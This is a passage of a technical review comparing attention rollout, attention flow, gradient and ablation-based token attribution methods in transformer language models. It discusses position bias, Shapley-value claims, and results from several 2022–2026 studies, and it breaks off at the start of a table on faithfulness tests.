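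In the theorem, the players are tokens from a single layer. A maximum-flow algorithm runs once on the whole attention graph, and a coalition's payoff is the flow that remains when all other players are blocked. Each token's Shapley value is then its outflow. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that tokens in the same layer have no connections with each other, so blocking one doesn't change the outflow of the others. A token therefore adds its own outflow to any coalition it joins.

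Metzger and colleagues object that tokens in the same layer can compete for the capacity of a later edge. In their example, one position attends to two tokens with a weight of 0.5 each, but the only edge from that position to the next layer has a capacity of 0.5. Either token alone can use all of that capacity, so each token's contribution depends on whether the other is already included. The Shapley values are 0.25 each, but a maximum-flow algorithm may assign 0.5 to one token and nothing to the other.

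The theorem holds if the flow is kept fixed and a coalition's payoff is defined as the sum of its members' outflows. But then it holds for any scores, because any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of the game in which a coalition's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Metzger and colleagues use this construction with a separate maximum flow for each token, and they call the result trivial. The construction would also work for rollout. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that rollout scores cannot be Shapley values, but their argument assumes that a missing token's attention passes to the others, which doesn't apply when the payoff is a simple sum.

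Azarkhalili and Libbrecht add that a joint flow problem often has several equally good solutions. They built the same problem in two equivalent ways, with the edges pointing in opposite directions, and the token scores differed for every sentence they tried. They added a penalty to make the flow unique. Abnar and Zuidema's original scores do not have this problem, because the maximum flow between one token and one output position is a single number, even if several sets of routes can carry it.

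A more basic limitation remains even when the scores are unique and the game accounts for competition. The payoff is flow through the attention graph, so the null-player guarantee gives zero credit only to tokens that carry no flow. A token that carries flow can still receive credit even if it does not affect the prediction. In the three-token example, the largest joint flow from Q to each coalition is as follows.

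| Tokens that may carry flow | Maximum flow |
|---|---|
| S | 0.85 |
| C | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.55 |
| S and C | 0.90 |
| S and Q | 1.00 |
| C and Q | 0.60 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The Shapley values of this flow game are 0.625 for S, 0.05 for C and 0.325 for Q. They add up to 1 and satisfy every condition. S gets the largest share even though its value vectors are already zero, so setting them to zero would not change Q's final vector, whatever happened to the other tokens. S is therefore a null player in a game where the payoff is Q's final vector and tokens are removed by setting their value vectors to zero.

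The guarantee never applies in an encoder without a mask. Every softmax weight is above zero, so each token can send some flow to [CLS] and none is a null player. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggest that if a token's flow drops to zero at some layer, the model must already have extracted all the token's information about the label. But the flow would not reach zero in an encoder without a mask, and nothing in the graph represents the label.

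They acknowledge that their payoff does not measure whether a prediction is correct, but say it reflects the model's confidence. It does not reflect confidence when the flow starts from a single [CLS] token, because the weights in each row sum to 1. The total flow is therefore always 1, whether the classifier is 51 or 99 per cent sure.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky chose flow partly because it takes little computation. Calculating exact Shapley values with the model's output as the payoff requires running the model on every subset of tokens, which is more than a million runs for a text of 20 tokens. Researchers can instead estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which tokens can be added, but the estimates can be imprecise.

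## Rollout and attention flow in Qwen3 and Llama follow token position

Abnar and Zuidema tested their two methods, rollout and attention flow, on models without a causal mask, but nearly all current language models have one. In October 2026, Tingan Jin, Shuhang Dong and Haosong Li published *RIFT*, a preprint that tests both methods on four decoders by replacing tokens in the prompt. Rollout agreed only weakly with the effects of the replacements, and attention flow hardly at all. Both scores depended mainly on how early a token came in the prompt. A third score, which follows a single path through the same attention weights, agreed much better with the effects.

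### Replacing twelve tokens per prompt

Three of the four models are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family (two with 1.7 billion parameters and one with 4 billion), and the fourth is Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They have 28 or 36 layers. Of the 576 prompts, 448 contain short records such as "river: M" and unrelated prose, and the model must answer with one letter. Single-hop prompts ask for the letter paired with a word. In two-hop prompts, the word is paired with a second word, which is paired with the letter. In first-value prompts, each word appears twice with different letters, and the model must return the first. The other 128 prompts come from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a single word from the paragraph.

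Jin and colleagues scored 12 tokens in each prompt: the ones that lead to the answer, some from other records or sentences, and filler words. They replaced each token with another of the same kind, for example a letter with an unused letter. They then measured the change in the difference between the answer's logit and the logit of a letter that was in none of the records. For SQuAD, they measured the change in the answer's log-probability. They tested each token with two random replacements and averaged the sizes of the two changes. Because the prompt keeps its length and format, the test measures the effect of a token's content but not of its presence.

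In an exploratory round on other prompts, the originally proposed score failed and the single-path score did well. The code, sample sizes and comparisons were therefore fixed before any effects were computed on the 576 new prompts, which were divided into nine datasets. The single-path score had to beat rollout, attention flow and simple closeness to the answer in every dataset, and it won all 27 comparisons.

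| Task | Prompts | Rollout | Attention flow | Closeness to the answer | Single-path score | Agreement of two replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 283 | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Two-hop | 34 | −0.03 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| First-value | 131 | 0.21 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| SQuAD | 128 | 0.32 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

These are Spearman correlations computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. The last column gives the correlation between the effects of the two random replacements. The single-path score can exceed that correlation because the other columns use the average of the two effects, which is less noisy.

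Rollout's best result here, 0.32, is less than half the 0.71 it reached in the verb-number model. The preprint notes that results vary with the setting and cites another 2026 study, HETA, in which rollout's agreement with patching was about 0.5.

Gradient times input also did poorly, reaching only 0.18 to 0.33 on the synthetic tasks, so a score computed from attention weights alone predicted the replacement effects better than one that uses the derivative of the answer. The comparison between scores also depends on how they are judged. When Jin and colleagues used gradient-based measures of sensitivity instead of replacements, rollout matched or beat the single-path score on two of the seven synthetic datasets.

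### Early tokens first

In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, attention flow ranked the 12 tokens exactly from earliest to latest, an order that can be produced without running the model. This also explains the −0.50 on two-hop prompts. The relevant records in those prompts came just before the question, so attention flow ranked the most important tokens last.

Llama's flow scores followed position less strictly, with correlations of −0.67 to −0.55 with closeness to the answer. For rollout, the correlations ranged from −0.91 to −0.54 across all nine datasets. The replacement effects were almost uncorrelated with position (−0.19 to 0.12).

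In one SQuAD prompt, the question is what type of animal onlookers claimed was piloting a boat. Of the 12 scored words, the answer, "monkey", had the largest effect when replaced. The single-path score ranked it first, while attention flow ranked the words in paragraph order. Any filler word before "monkey" therefore got a higher flow score, however little replacing the filler word changed the answer. Over the 64 SQuAD prompts for each model, the single-path score ranked the answer word first 55 times for Qwen3 and 60 times for Llama. Rollout and attention flow did so at most 13 times.

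### Counting the routes

The bias comes from the shape of the attention graph. A route from an input token to the answer position takes one edge per layer. Under a causal mask, each edge either stays at the same position or moves to a later one. If the token is $d$ positions before the answer and the model has $L$ layers, the route has to divide $d$ forward steps among $L$ layers. The number of ways to do this is

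$$N(d, L) = \binom{d + L - 1}{L - 1}$$

With three layers, a token one position back has three routes, because the one step back can happen in any layer. A token ten positions back has 66 routes.

| Positions before the answer | Routes with 3 layers | Routes with 28 layers | Attention flow if all edges have capacity $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $c$ |
| 1 | 3 | 28 | $2c$ |
| 10 | 66 | about 350 million | $11c$ |
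| 100 | 5,151 | about $3 \times 10^{27}$ | $101c$ |

If all edges have the same weight $c$, the rollout score is $c^L$ times the number of routes. In the three-layer case, a token ten positions back gets 22 times as much credit as a token one position back. Attention flow grows more slowly because many routes share edges. A set of routes that share no edges has at most $d + 1$ members. Each moves to a different position in the first layer, stays there until the last layer, and then moves to the answer position. The flow is therefore $(d+1)c$, which is 5.5 times as high at distance 10 as at distance 1.

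Real edges are not equal, since each row of attention weights must sum to 1, and this puts another limit on attention flow. All flow into the answer position passes through the last layer, so a token's flow cannot exceed the total weight of the last-layer edges from its own position and later ones. For example, if the answer position is the fourth in a text and has last-layer attention weights of 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, mixing in the identity matrix turns these into 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.6. The limits for the four tokens are 1.0, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60.

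The limit on a token's flow falls from the earliest token to the latest whatever the attention weights are, because an earlier token's total includes everything in a later token's total. Jin and colleagues found that the flow exactly equaled this limit in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 1.7B model. In that model, a token's own attention weight therefore affects only how far its score is above the next token's, not the order of the scores.

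Rollout becomes biased more gradually. When the attention graph of the smaller Qwen3 models was cut off after two layers, rollout still favoured tokens near the answer, with a correlation of 0.59 with closeness. With all 28 layers, it favoured distant tokens, and the correlation was −0.66. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a model without residual connections, the first token's share of the rollout approaches 1 for every position as the number of layers grows. As rollout traces credit back from the answer, each layer either keeps the credit at the same position or moves it to an earlier one. Softmax weights are never zero, so some credit reaches the first token in every layer and stays there. Limiting each token's attention to a window of recent tokens slows this but does not prevent it.

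In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) make an earlier version of the path-counting argument, which treats the surplus of routes as a real advantage for early tokens. They prove that the final position's sensitivity to an input token is at most a constant times a sum over weighted routes. They also report that Gemini 1.5 was better at returning the first digit of a long string than the last. When asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 digits. But the sum over routes is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that early tokens have a large influence, and in the 576 prompts they had no general advantage.

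### The path of least resistance

The single-path score treats the attention graph as an electrical network. It uses the same edges as rollout, with weights $c = 0.5A + 0.5I$, and gives each edge resistance $1/c$. A route's resistance is the sum of its edges' resistances, and a token's score is 1 divided by the lowest resistance of any route from it to the answer position. When all edges have equal weight, every route has resistance $L/c$, so all tokens get the same score regardless of how many routes they have.

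Checking $10^{27}$ routes one by one would be impossible, but a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best one by working down from the last layer:

1. The answer position after the last layer gets the value 0, and all other positions there get infinity.
2. One layer further down, each position $j$ looks at every edge to a position $i$ at or after it. It adds the edge's resistance to the value of $i$ and keeps the smallest result: $B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\,[\,1/c_\ell(i,j) + B_\ell(i)\,]$.
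3. Once this has been done for every layer, the score of input token $s$ is $1/B_0(s)$.

The calculation took 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds per prompt. Replacing every token of a SQuAD prompt once would take 4.4 seconds with Qwen3 and 11.4 with Llama. Attention flow took about 73 seconds with the solver that Jin and colleagues used, which is longer than the replacement experiment it is meant to make unnecessary.

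Staying at the same position adds between 1 and 2 to a route's total in each layer. Moving to another position adds 10 if the attention weight is 0.2, and 200 if it is 0.01. The best route has the lowest total, so it avoids weak links and usually moves only once. The best route from the token that held the answer went straight to the answer position in 94 to 100 per cent of prompts, depending on the dataset. In the smaller Qwen3 models, this move was usually in layer 20 on the synthetic tasks.

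Like rollout, this score can credit a token that has nothing to pass on. In the three-token example, where S has a value vector of zero, the best route from S to Q has a resistance of 1/1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5. The best routes from Q and C have resistances of about 3.6 and 21.7, so S still ranks first. On the real prompts, including the lengths of the value vectors in the edge weights made little difference on the synthetic tasks and slightly lowered the correlations on SQuAD, possibly because the 12 scored tokens were ordinary words and letters, few of which are likely to have been attention sinks.

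It is unclear why one route should predict a token's effect. If the attention weights stayed fixed and the rest of the model only passed vectors along, the effect would be the sum over all routes, which is what rollout calculates. Jin and colleagues suggest that the important content travels through a few strong routes, since other studies have found heads that specialise in copying and retrieval. They call this "a hypothesis, not a proof", and did not intervene on layer 20 to test whether the model reads the answer there.

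Simpler scores did almost as well as the single-path score. One of them rates each route by its weakest edge and uses the route with the highest rating, and it tied with the single-path score in four of the nine datasets. Another averages attention weights over heads and takes the largest weight that the answer position gives a token in any layer. Its correlations with the replacement effects were roughly 0.38 to 0.60, compared with 0.03 to 0.37 for rollout. The attention weights of these models therefore contain information about which tokens matter, but rollout and attention flow lose much of it when they add up the routes.

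Much of the single-path score's success comes from telling the relevant records apart from everything else. On the synthetic tasks, an indicator that only marks the tokens of the relevant records would reach a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70, higher than the single-path score's. Among the other tokens, whose effects were small and noisy, the single-path score's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. The score is good for finding the words that carry an answer, but there is much less evidence that it can rank the remaining words.

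### Short prompts and one-token answers

The prompts had at most 307 tokens and every answer was a single token, so the study provides little evidence about long documents or multi-sentence answers. The largest model had 4 billion parameters. On SQuAD, Jin and colleagues used only the questions each model answered correctly, 72 per cent of those tried for Qwen3 and 43 per cent for Llama.

The choice of tokens also affects the correlations. Relevant tokens are rare in a 200-token prompt but common among the 12 that were scored, which favors any score that separates relevant tokens from filler. Like any test that replaces one token at a time, this one can also miss redundant information.

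No independent group has replicated the results yet. An AI coding agent helped write the experiment code, and the authors say they checked all reported numbers against the experiment records. They tested only the standard versions of rollout and attention flow, without correction for position.

### Dividing by the number of positions

Abnar and Zuidema, who had warned of this bias, recommend normalising by the receptive field (the set of positions a token can attend to) before applying either method to a decoder, but they give no formula.

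Metzger and colleagues proposed one for attention flow. They require that if all edges had the same capacity $c$, every token should get a score of $c$. For the flow from token $m$ to the prediction of token $n$ in a sequence of $O$ tokens, they divide by

$$1 + (O - (n - m)) - m$$

In this formula as printed, $m$ cancels out and leaves $1 + O - n$. The divisor is the same for every input token, so it cannot change their ranking. They also say the bias favors later tokens, which is the opposite of what the equal-capacity calculation gives. In GPT-2 and a dialogue model based on it, they still found that the first token contributed most to the flow, whatever the text. For the dialogue model, they suspected that the cause was the training data, which came from Reddit and contained many very short messages.

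The divisor $d + 1$, the number of positions from the token to the answer, meets their requirement. In the example with four tokens, it turns the limits of 1.0, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 into 0.25, 0.23, 0.33 and 0.60. The last token now has the highest value, because the 0.5 added for the residual connection is no longer outweighed by a long sum. Dividing by the number of positions can thus replace a bias towards early tokens with one towards late tokens. Metzger and colleagues illustrated their method with examples and did not test it by ablation.

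### Measuring the residual connection

Like Silva and colleagues, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, replace rollout's fixed 0.5 with a share that they measure in every layer. If $X$ is the matrix of vectors entering the layer, $U$ is what attention adds, and $X' = X + U$, then attention's share is

$$\lambda = \frac{\|X'\| + \|U\| - \|X\|}{2\|X'\|}$$

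If an update is a tenth as long as the incoming vectors and points the same way, $\lambda$ is $(11 + 1 - 10)/22$, or about 0.09. Rollout then multiplies the matrices $(1-\lambda)I + \lambda A$.

They used ten decoders, including Qwen3-8B, and three collections of text. For each position in a 256-token text, they averaged the gradient of the model's prediction over many texts. This gave a profile of influence by position, which in many models is U-shaped, with high influence at both ends. They then measured how far the credit would have to move, as a share of the text's length, to turn this profile into the one that rollout predicts.

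| Attention's share in each layer | Distance from gradients, all models and texts | Distance from blank-out, ten models | Distance from gradients, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual connection) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Measured | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The last column and the blank-out test use one collection of web texts. Standard rollout did hardly better than a version with no residual connection. It did better on Wikipedia texts of 2,048 tokens for three of the older models, where its distance was between 0.15 and 0.20, close to the measured version's 0.14 to 0.16. On the same texts, its distance for the Qwen models was still 0.55 or more.

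Herasimchyk and colleagues also show why a fixed share fails in deep models. They extend the proof by Wu and colleagues and find that the first token eventually receives all the credit if the sum of the shares $\lambda$ over the layers is infinite, but not if it is finite. With a fixed share of 0.5, the sum grows by 0.5 with every layer, so the residual connection only delays the collapse.

With 28 layers and an attention share of 0.5, a route takes 14 attention steps on average, and routes with at most one attention step get about one ten-millionth of the total weight. With a share of 0.05, the average falls to 1.4 steps, and routes with at most one get 59 per cent of the weight. Standard rollout therefore gives almost no weight to the direct routes that the single-path score nearly always picked for the answer-bearing token.

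Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, finds the U shape even in untrained models. He considers a decoder with $H$ layers in which every position attends equally to itself and all earlier positions, and attention has the same share $\alpha$ in every layer. Early tokens gain credit because many routes lead from them to the output through the attention layers, and the last token keeps $(1-\alpha)^H$ of the credit through the residual connection alone. His formula had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measured gradients in an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers. The peak at the end appears only when $\alpha$ is small. With 24 layers and $\alpha = 0.1$, the last token keeps 8 per cent of the credit, compared with an average of 0.05 per cent per token in a text of 2,048 tokens. With the $\alpha = 0.5$ of standard rollout, the last token keeps almost nothing through the residual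 connection, and the peak disappears.

He criticises Herasimchyk and colleagues for partly circular reasoning, because they take the shares from trained models and then attribute the U shape to the architecture. This is a fair objection to their claim about where the U shape comes from, but it matters less for their predictions, because they calculate the shares without gradients or blank-out. When they made the attention updates 20 per cent weaker or stronger in six models, rollout correctly predicted which way influence shifted in all 24 comparisons.

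### Average positions and single tokens

Both studies find that standard rollout gives too much credit to early tokens. The rollout that matched measured influence is a different version and passed a different test, so its success does not contradict the results from the 576 prompts.

A score can match the average influence of each position and still not show which token mattered in a single text. Suppose three positions have effects of (6, 0, 0) in one text, (0, 6, 0) in another and (0, 0, 6) in a third. The average is (2, 2, 2). A method that always returns (2, 2, 2) matches this average, but it gives all three positions equal credit in every text, when only one of them had any effect.

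The corrected rollout works this way for five of the ten models, which use ALiBi, a method that lowers the attention score between two tokens as the distance between them grows. Herasimchyk and colleagues removed everything from the attention scores except this penalty and the causal mask, so the resulting scores are identical for every text of the same length. They averaged the measured shares over many texts, and for Falcon-7B the calculated scores were only 0.03 away from this measured profile. The Qwen models encode position differently, and the calculation for them uses average contributions that include the value vectors, so its success does not show that attention weights alone are enough. Herasimchyk and colleagues say that their target is position bias, not attribution for a particular input.

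Average influence by position also changes very little when the words are scrambled, so it cannot identify the word that determined an answer. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh, in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), measured these positional profiles in four decoders and found a correlation above 0.99 between the profiles before and after scrambling.

Position made almost no difference to the effects in the 576 prompts, but the average profiles are clearly uneven. The choice of tokens probably explains much of this discrepancy. Jin and colleagues compared answer-bearing tokens with filler, and these differ by much more than any effect of position. Few of their 12 tokens can have come from the very end of the prompt, where influence is usually high. Blank-out also differs from replacing one word with another. It sets a token's embedding to zero, which at the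 first position may disrupt an attention sink that a word replacement would mostly leave intact.

Neither study tested whether rollout with measured shares can find the important tokens in a single prompt. When attention's share is small, most of the credit that moves between positions moves in a single step, so a token's rollout score is close to a weighted average, across layers, of the attention weight from the answer position to that token. Jin and colleagues tested the unweighted average of these weights, and it did clearly worse than the single-path score in eight of the nine datasets.

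## Attention, gradients and ablation compared on the same language models

Several studies have scored the same texts in the same model with both rollout and gradients, and checked the scores against ablation or patching. Rollout often beats plain gradients but usually does worse than integrated gradients. In one of the largest comparisons, raw attention weights did better than all three on most tasks.

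### Two earlier tests on encoders

Attention weights have no sign, so a high weight doesn't show whether a token supports the prediction or counts against it. In "a dull film with a superb score", the word "superb" might get the most attention even though deleting it would make a negative verdict more certain. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022), Liu, Li and colleagues removed the highest-scored input and checked whether the output moved in the direction the score implied. Most of the methods they tested had problems with this check, raw attention in particular.

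A year later, Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, proposed Value Zeroing, a form of ablation that leaves the attention weights unchanged. It sets the value vector of token $j$ to zero in all heads of one layer while the model computes the output for token $i$. The score is the cosine distance between the new and original output vectors. Because these vectors are taken at the end of the layer, the score also reflects the residual connection, normalisation and the feed-forward network. The sink S in the three-token example would get a score of zero, since its value vector is already zero.

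Mohebbi and colleagues tested Value Zeroing on BERT with sentences in which a single word decides the grammar. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT picked the right word 96 per cent of the time, but raw attention from the blank gave the decisive words less credit than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors helped considerably. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the decisive words more credit than the other methods for tracing how tokens mix. The test assumes that BERT uses the decisive word. BERT's accuracy makes this plausible, but measuring how much credit the word receives does not establish it.

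*Contribution Weights* later extended the zeroing to all layers at once, and a 2026 comparison on Llama and Mistral, described below, uses Value Zeroing as one of its baselines.

### Patching the top-ranked tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) measured credit to uninvolved tokens most directly, in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. They tested two decoders, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1 (70 billion), on 2,000 texts from three collections. They had each method rank a text's tokens by importance for the next word, then replaced the top-ranked tokens' contributions to the predicted position with activations from a reference run and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct word fell.

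Their misattribution rate is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked tokens for which this fall is below 0.01. A fall of 0.01 lowers the probability by about 1 per cent of its value, so these tokens play almost no part in the prediction under this intervention.

| Ranking method | Correlation with patching, GPT-J / Llama | Effect of patching the top five, GPT-J / Llama | Misattribution rate, GPT-J / Llama |
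|---|---|---|---|
| Token gradients | 0.41 / 0.40 | 0.067 / 0.064 | 35% / 36% |
| Rollout | 0.49 / 0.47 | 0.081 / 0.079 | 30% / 31% |
| HETA without its gate | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.089 / 0.086 | 27% / 28% |
| Causal tracing | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.105 / 0.101 | 21% / 23% |
| HETA | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.143 / 0.139 | 12% / 14% |

About three of rollout's top ten tokens had almost no effect, and gradients did slightly worse. The table has no row for a random ranking, so it does not show how much better than chance either method is. The rate also appears to count a token as misattributed if patching it raises the log-probability, even though such a token would affect the prediction by making it less likely.

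HETA combines three quantities for each token $i$:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(0.5\, S_i + 0.5\, I_i)$$

The gate $M_i$ is a version of rollout that follows only routes ending at the predicted position and weights them by the length of the token's transformed value vector. $S_i$ measures curvature, the second derivatives of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. $I_i$ measures how much masking the token changes the distribution over next words.

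Most of HETA's improvement over rollout in agreement with patching came from adding the gate. The version without the gate had a correlation of only 0.53 on GPT-J, close to rollout's 0.49, even though it also contains $I_i$, an ablation score that we would expect to give it an advantage over a method that never intervenes on the input. Attention therefore seems to contain useful information that masking and curvature miss, at least once the value vectors are included.

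The ranking in the causal tracing row comes from interventions alone, yet its correlation with the patching effects was only about 0.6. Two ways of intervening on the same tokens can disagree considerably, which limits how much we can conclude from any single correlation.

The patching table does not include integrated gradients, which did better than rollout in another of the paper's experiments. Pramanik and colleagues moved value vectors from a text containing the evidence for an answer into a text without it, then checked whether a method's five top-ranked tokens included one from the evidence. Averaged over four models, this happened in 41 per cent of cases for rollout, 52 per cent for integrated gradients and 86 per cent for HETA.

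Some of the paper's other figures are hard to reconcile with its definitions. One measure subtracts the credit given to an irrelevant story from the credit given to marked words in a relevant passage. Because all the credit in a text sums to 1, the result cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values of up to 5.10 for HETA and above 2 for four other methods. On Llama-3.1 70B, four of the ten methods also have the same value of one faithfulness score on all three text collections. The patching table has no visible problem of this kind, but another group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact rates.

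Rollout scored between −0.39 and −0.52 on the measure with the irrelevant story, the lowest of all the methods. This test always puts the story first, where a bias towards early tokens lowers the score most. Integrated gradients also scored below zero in all four models, so the story's position may not explain the whole result.

### Zeroing tokens in Llama, Qwen and Mistral

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, compared a wider set of attention and gradient scores. They ranked the tokens of each text and replaced the embeddings of the top-ranked ones with zeros, a few more at a time. If the ranking is good, the probability of the correct next word should fall quickly. Disruption is the area under this probability curve, so lower is better. To measure recovery, they zeroed everything except the top-ranked tokens, which should preserve the probability if the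 ranking is good. Their total score is recovery minus disruption.

The table gives the totals for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: completing factual sentences (Known 1000), answering questions about a paragraph (SQuAD v2.0), and classifying film reviews (IMDb).

| Score | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2.0 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
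| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Input × gradient | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention did better than integrated gradients on all three tasks and came within three points of the new method on SQuAD. Zeroing the tokens it ranked highest gave a disruption of 17.1, compared with 50.6 for a random order. Rollout uses the same attention matrices, but its total on SQuAD was less than half as high. Jin and colleagues found a similar loss when they replaced words in prompts for Qwen3 and Llama.

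Rollout scored higher than plain gradients on SQuAD and IMDb but lower on Known 1000. On SQuAD, it also scored higher than plain gradients in the three other models that Jantsch and colleagues tested on that task, Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. In Qwen3-4B it also beat integrated gradients, 22.3 to 8.6. That result is an exception, since in Mistral-7B integrated gradients scored 47.3 and rollout 28.9.

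On Known 1000, rollout did worse than a random order in Llama-3.1-8B and in four other models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shortfall came almost entirely from recovery, which was 15.7 for rollout and 22.8 for the random order. Rollout's bias towards early tokens may be responsible. In a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", keeping only the first words preserves the subject but removes the words indicating that the answer is a city. On SQuAD, only the paragraph loses tokens, so the prompt always includes the full question.

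Raw attention did worse than random in BERT but was among the best scores here. The treatment of attention sinks could explain much of this difference. Jantsch and colleagues excluded special tokens from the ranking on Known 1000 and ranked only the words of the paragraph or review on the other two tasks. The opening marker, which receives much of a language model's attention, therefore could not rank near the top. Excluding the marker afterwards does not fix rollout in the same way, because rollout has already multiplied the weights on the marker into the credit for the other tokens.

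Even the ranking of the attention scores depends on the model and the task. On film reviews in Llama-2-7B, mean attention had the highest total (31.9), ahead of Layer-wise Target Propagation (26.3). Rollout scored −27.8, far below the −1.2 for a random order.

### Tracing the answer backwards

Layer-wise Target Propagation starts from the vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit and carries it backwards through the layers. At each layer, it computes the direction in the incoming vectors that would have raised the logit. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction computed at the input. The method resembles input × gradient, but it uses different rules for the non-linear steps and gives each route through a layer a fixed share.

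In the attention step, half of the weight goes to the value vectors, which determine what a head passes on. The other half goes to the queries and keys, which determine where it attends. The rule for the second half comes from Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), who developed it in *AttnLRP*, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. For position $i$ reading position $j$, the rule uses

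$$\delta_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(v_j - \mu_i)\cdot t$$

where $\mu_i = \sum_k a_{ik}v_k$ is the head's average value and $t$ is the direction that would raise the answer's logit. The result is the rate at which the head's contribution changes when the score between $i$ and $j$ rises before the softmax.

In the single-layer example with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 on S, C and Q, only C had a non-zero value, namely 1. The average is 0.1, so for a target that simply reads off the head's output the rule gives:

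- S: 0.8 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.08
- C: 0.1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.09
- Q: 0.1 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.01

S gets a negative score even though its value vector is zero, because more attention to S leaves less for C. The negative sign is correct, since deleting S raised the output from 0.1 to 0.5. Value Zeroing does not detect this effect, and raw attention gives S a large positive score.

It is not settled whether a score should include this second half. On IMDb, Jantsch and colleagues obtained a total of 38.3 with the balanced rule, 28.4 when the attention step used only the value vectors, and 6.8 when it used only queries and keys. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* found instead that passing relevance through the value vectors alone brought the scores closer to leave-one-out. The two studies use different propagation rules elsewhere in the network and different measures of success, so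 their results do not directly contradict each other.

The new method is also fast, taking 129 seconds for the SQuAD experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5,371 seconds for activation patching. Its scores can be negative or positive, so they could pass the test by Liu and colleagues. HETA's scores can't distinguish support from opposition, because none of the three quantities in its formula is ever negative.

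### How gradients go wrong

In the function by Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient was zero because the output had stopped rising. Pramanik and colleagues give an example at the other end, where the output has not yet begun to rise:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 2)$$

At (0, 0) the output is 0 and both derivatives are 0, so neither input gets any credit. Raising $x_1$ to 2.1 would give an output of 0.1. Integrated gradients also return zero if the baseline is (−1, −1), because the function is flat along the line from there to (0, 0).

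Pramanik and colleagues use the example to argue for including curvature, but it does not support that conclusion. The function is flat around (0, 0), so its second derivatives are zero there too. Masking an input by setting it to zero also changes nothing, since both inputs are already zero. HETA would therefore give the same answer as the gradient. It is also debatable whether integrated gradients fail here, since the output is the same at the baseline and at the input, leaving no difference to distribute. The example shows that what an input contributed and whether changing it could change the output are separate questions.

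Real models compute smooth functions, not perfectly flat ones, but a weaker form of the problem remains. The derivative can be tiny where replacing a whole word, which is a large step, would have a clear effect. If this happens to some tokens and not others, it changes the ranking.

Gradients can also change erratically between inputs that differ only slightly. Jantsch and colleagues measured how far the sum of all token scores was from the answer's logit on 200 factual prompts. The average normalised error was 6.6 for plain gradients, with a standard deviation of 9.8, compared with 1.0 for input × gradient and 0.7 for Layer-wise Target Propagation. Plain gradients measure sensitivity and aren't meant to sum to the logit, but such a wide spread makes their size hard to interpret across prompts.

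Input × gradient totalled 29.2 on SQuAD and Layer-wise Target Propagation totalled 74.8, although each needs only one backward pass. Using a backward pass therefore does not by itself cause these faults. Much of the difference between the two totals comes from the rules for softmax, normalisation and the feed-forward network.

### Scores that win by keeping more words

A method can also do better on a faithfulness test because of how the test uses the method's attribution scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two popular tests, Soft-NS and Soft-NC. HETA's main results rely on both tests.

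The tests do not delete a fixed number of words. They scale a method's scores to lie between 0 and 1 and treat each score as a probability. For Soft-NS, a word with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding nine times in ten, and otherwise a zero vector takes its place. If $D'$ is the resulting change in the model's output distribution and $D_0$ is the change when every embedding is zero, then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D')}{D_0}$$

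A high result means the kept words are enough to preserve the output. Soft-NC reverses the probabilities, so high-scored words are usually removed, and divides the resulting change by $D_0$. A high Soft-NC result means the removed words mattered.

A method that generally gives words high scores keeps more words in the first test and removes more in the second, whether or not those are the right words. Huang and Chan show how large this effect is for film reviews in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

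| Score | Average number of words kept | Soft-NS | Soft-NC |
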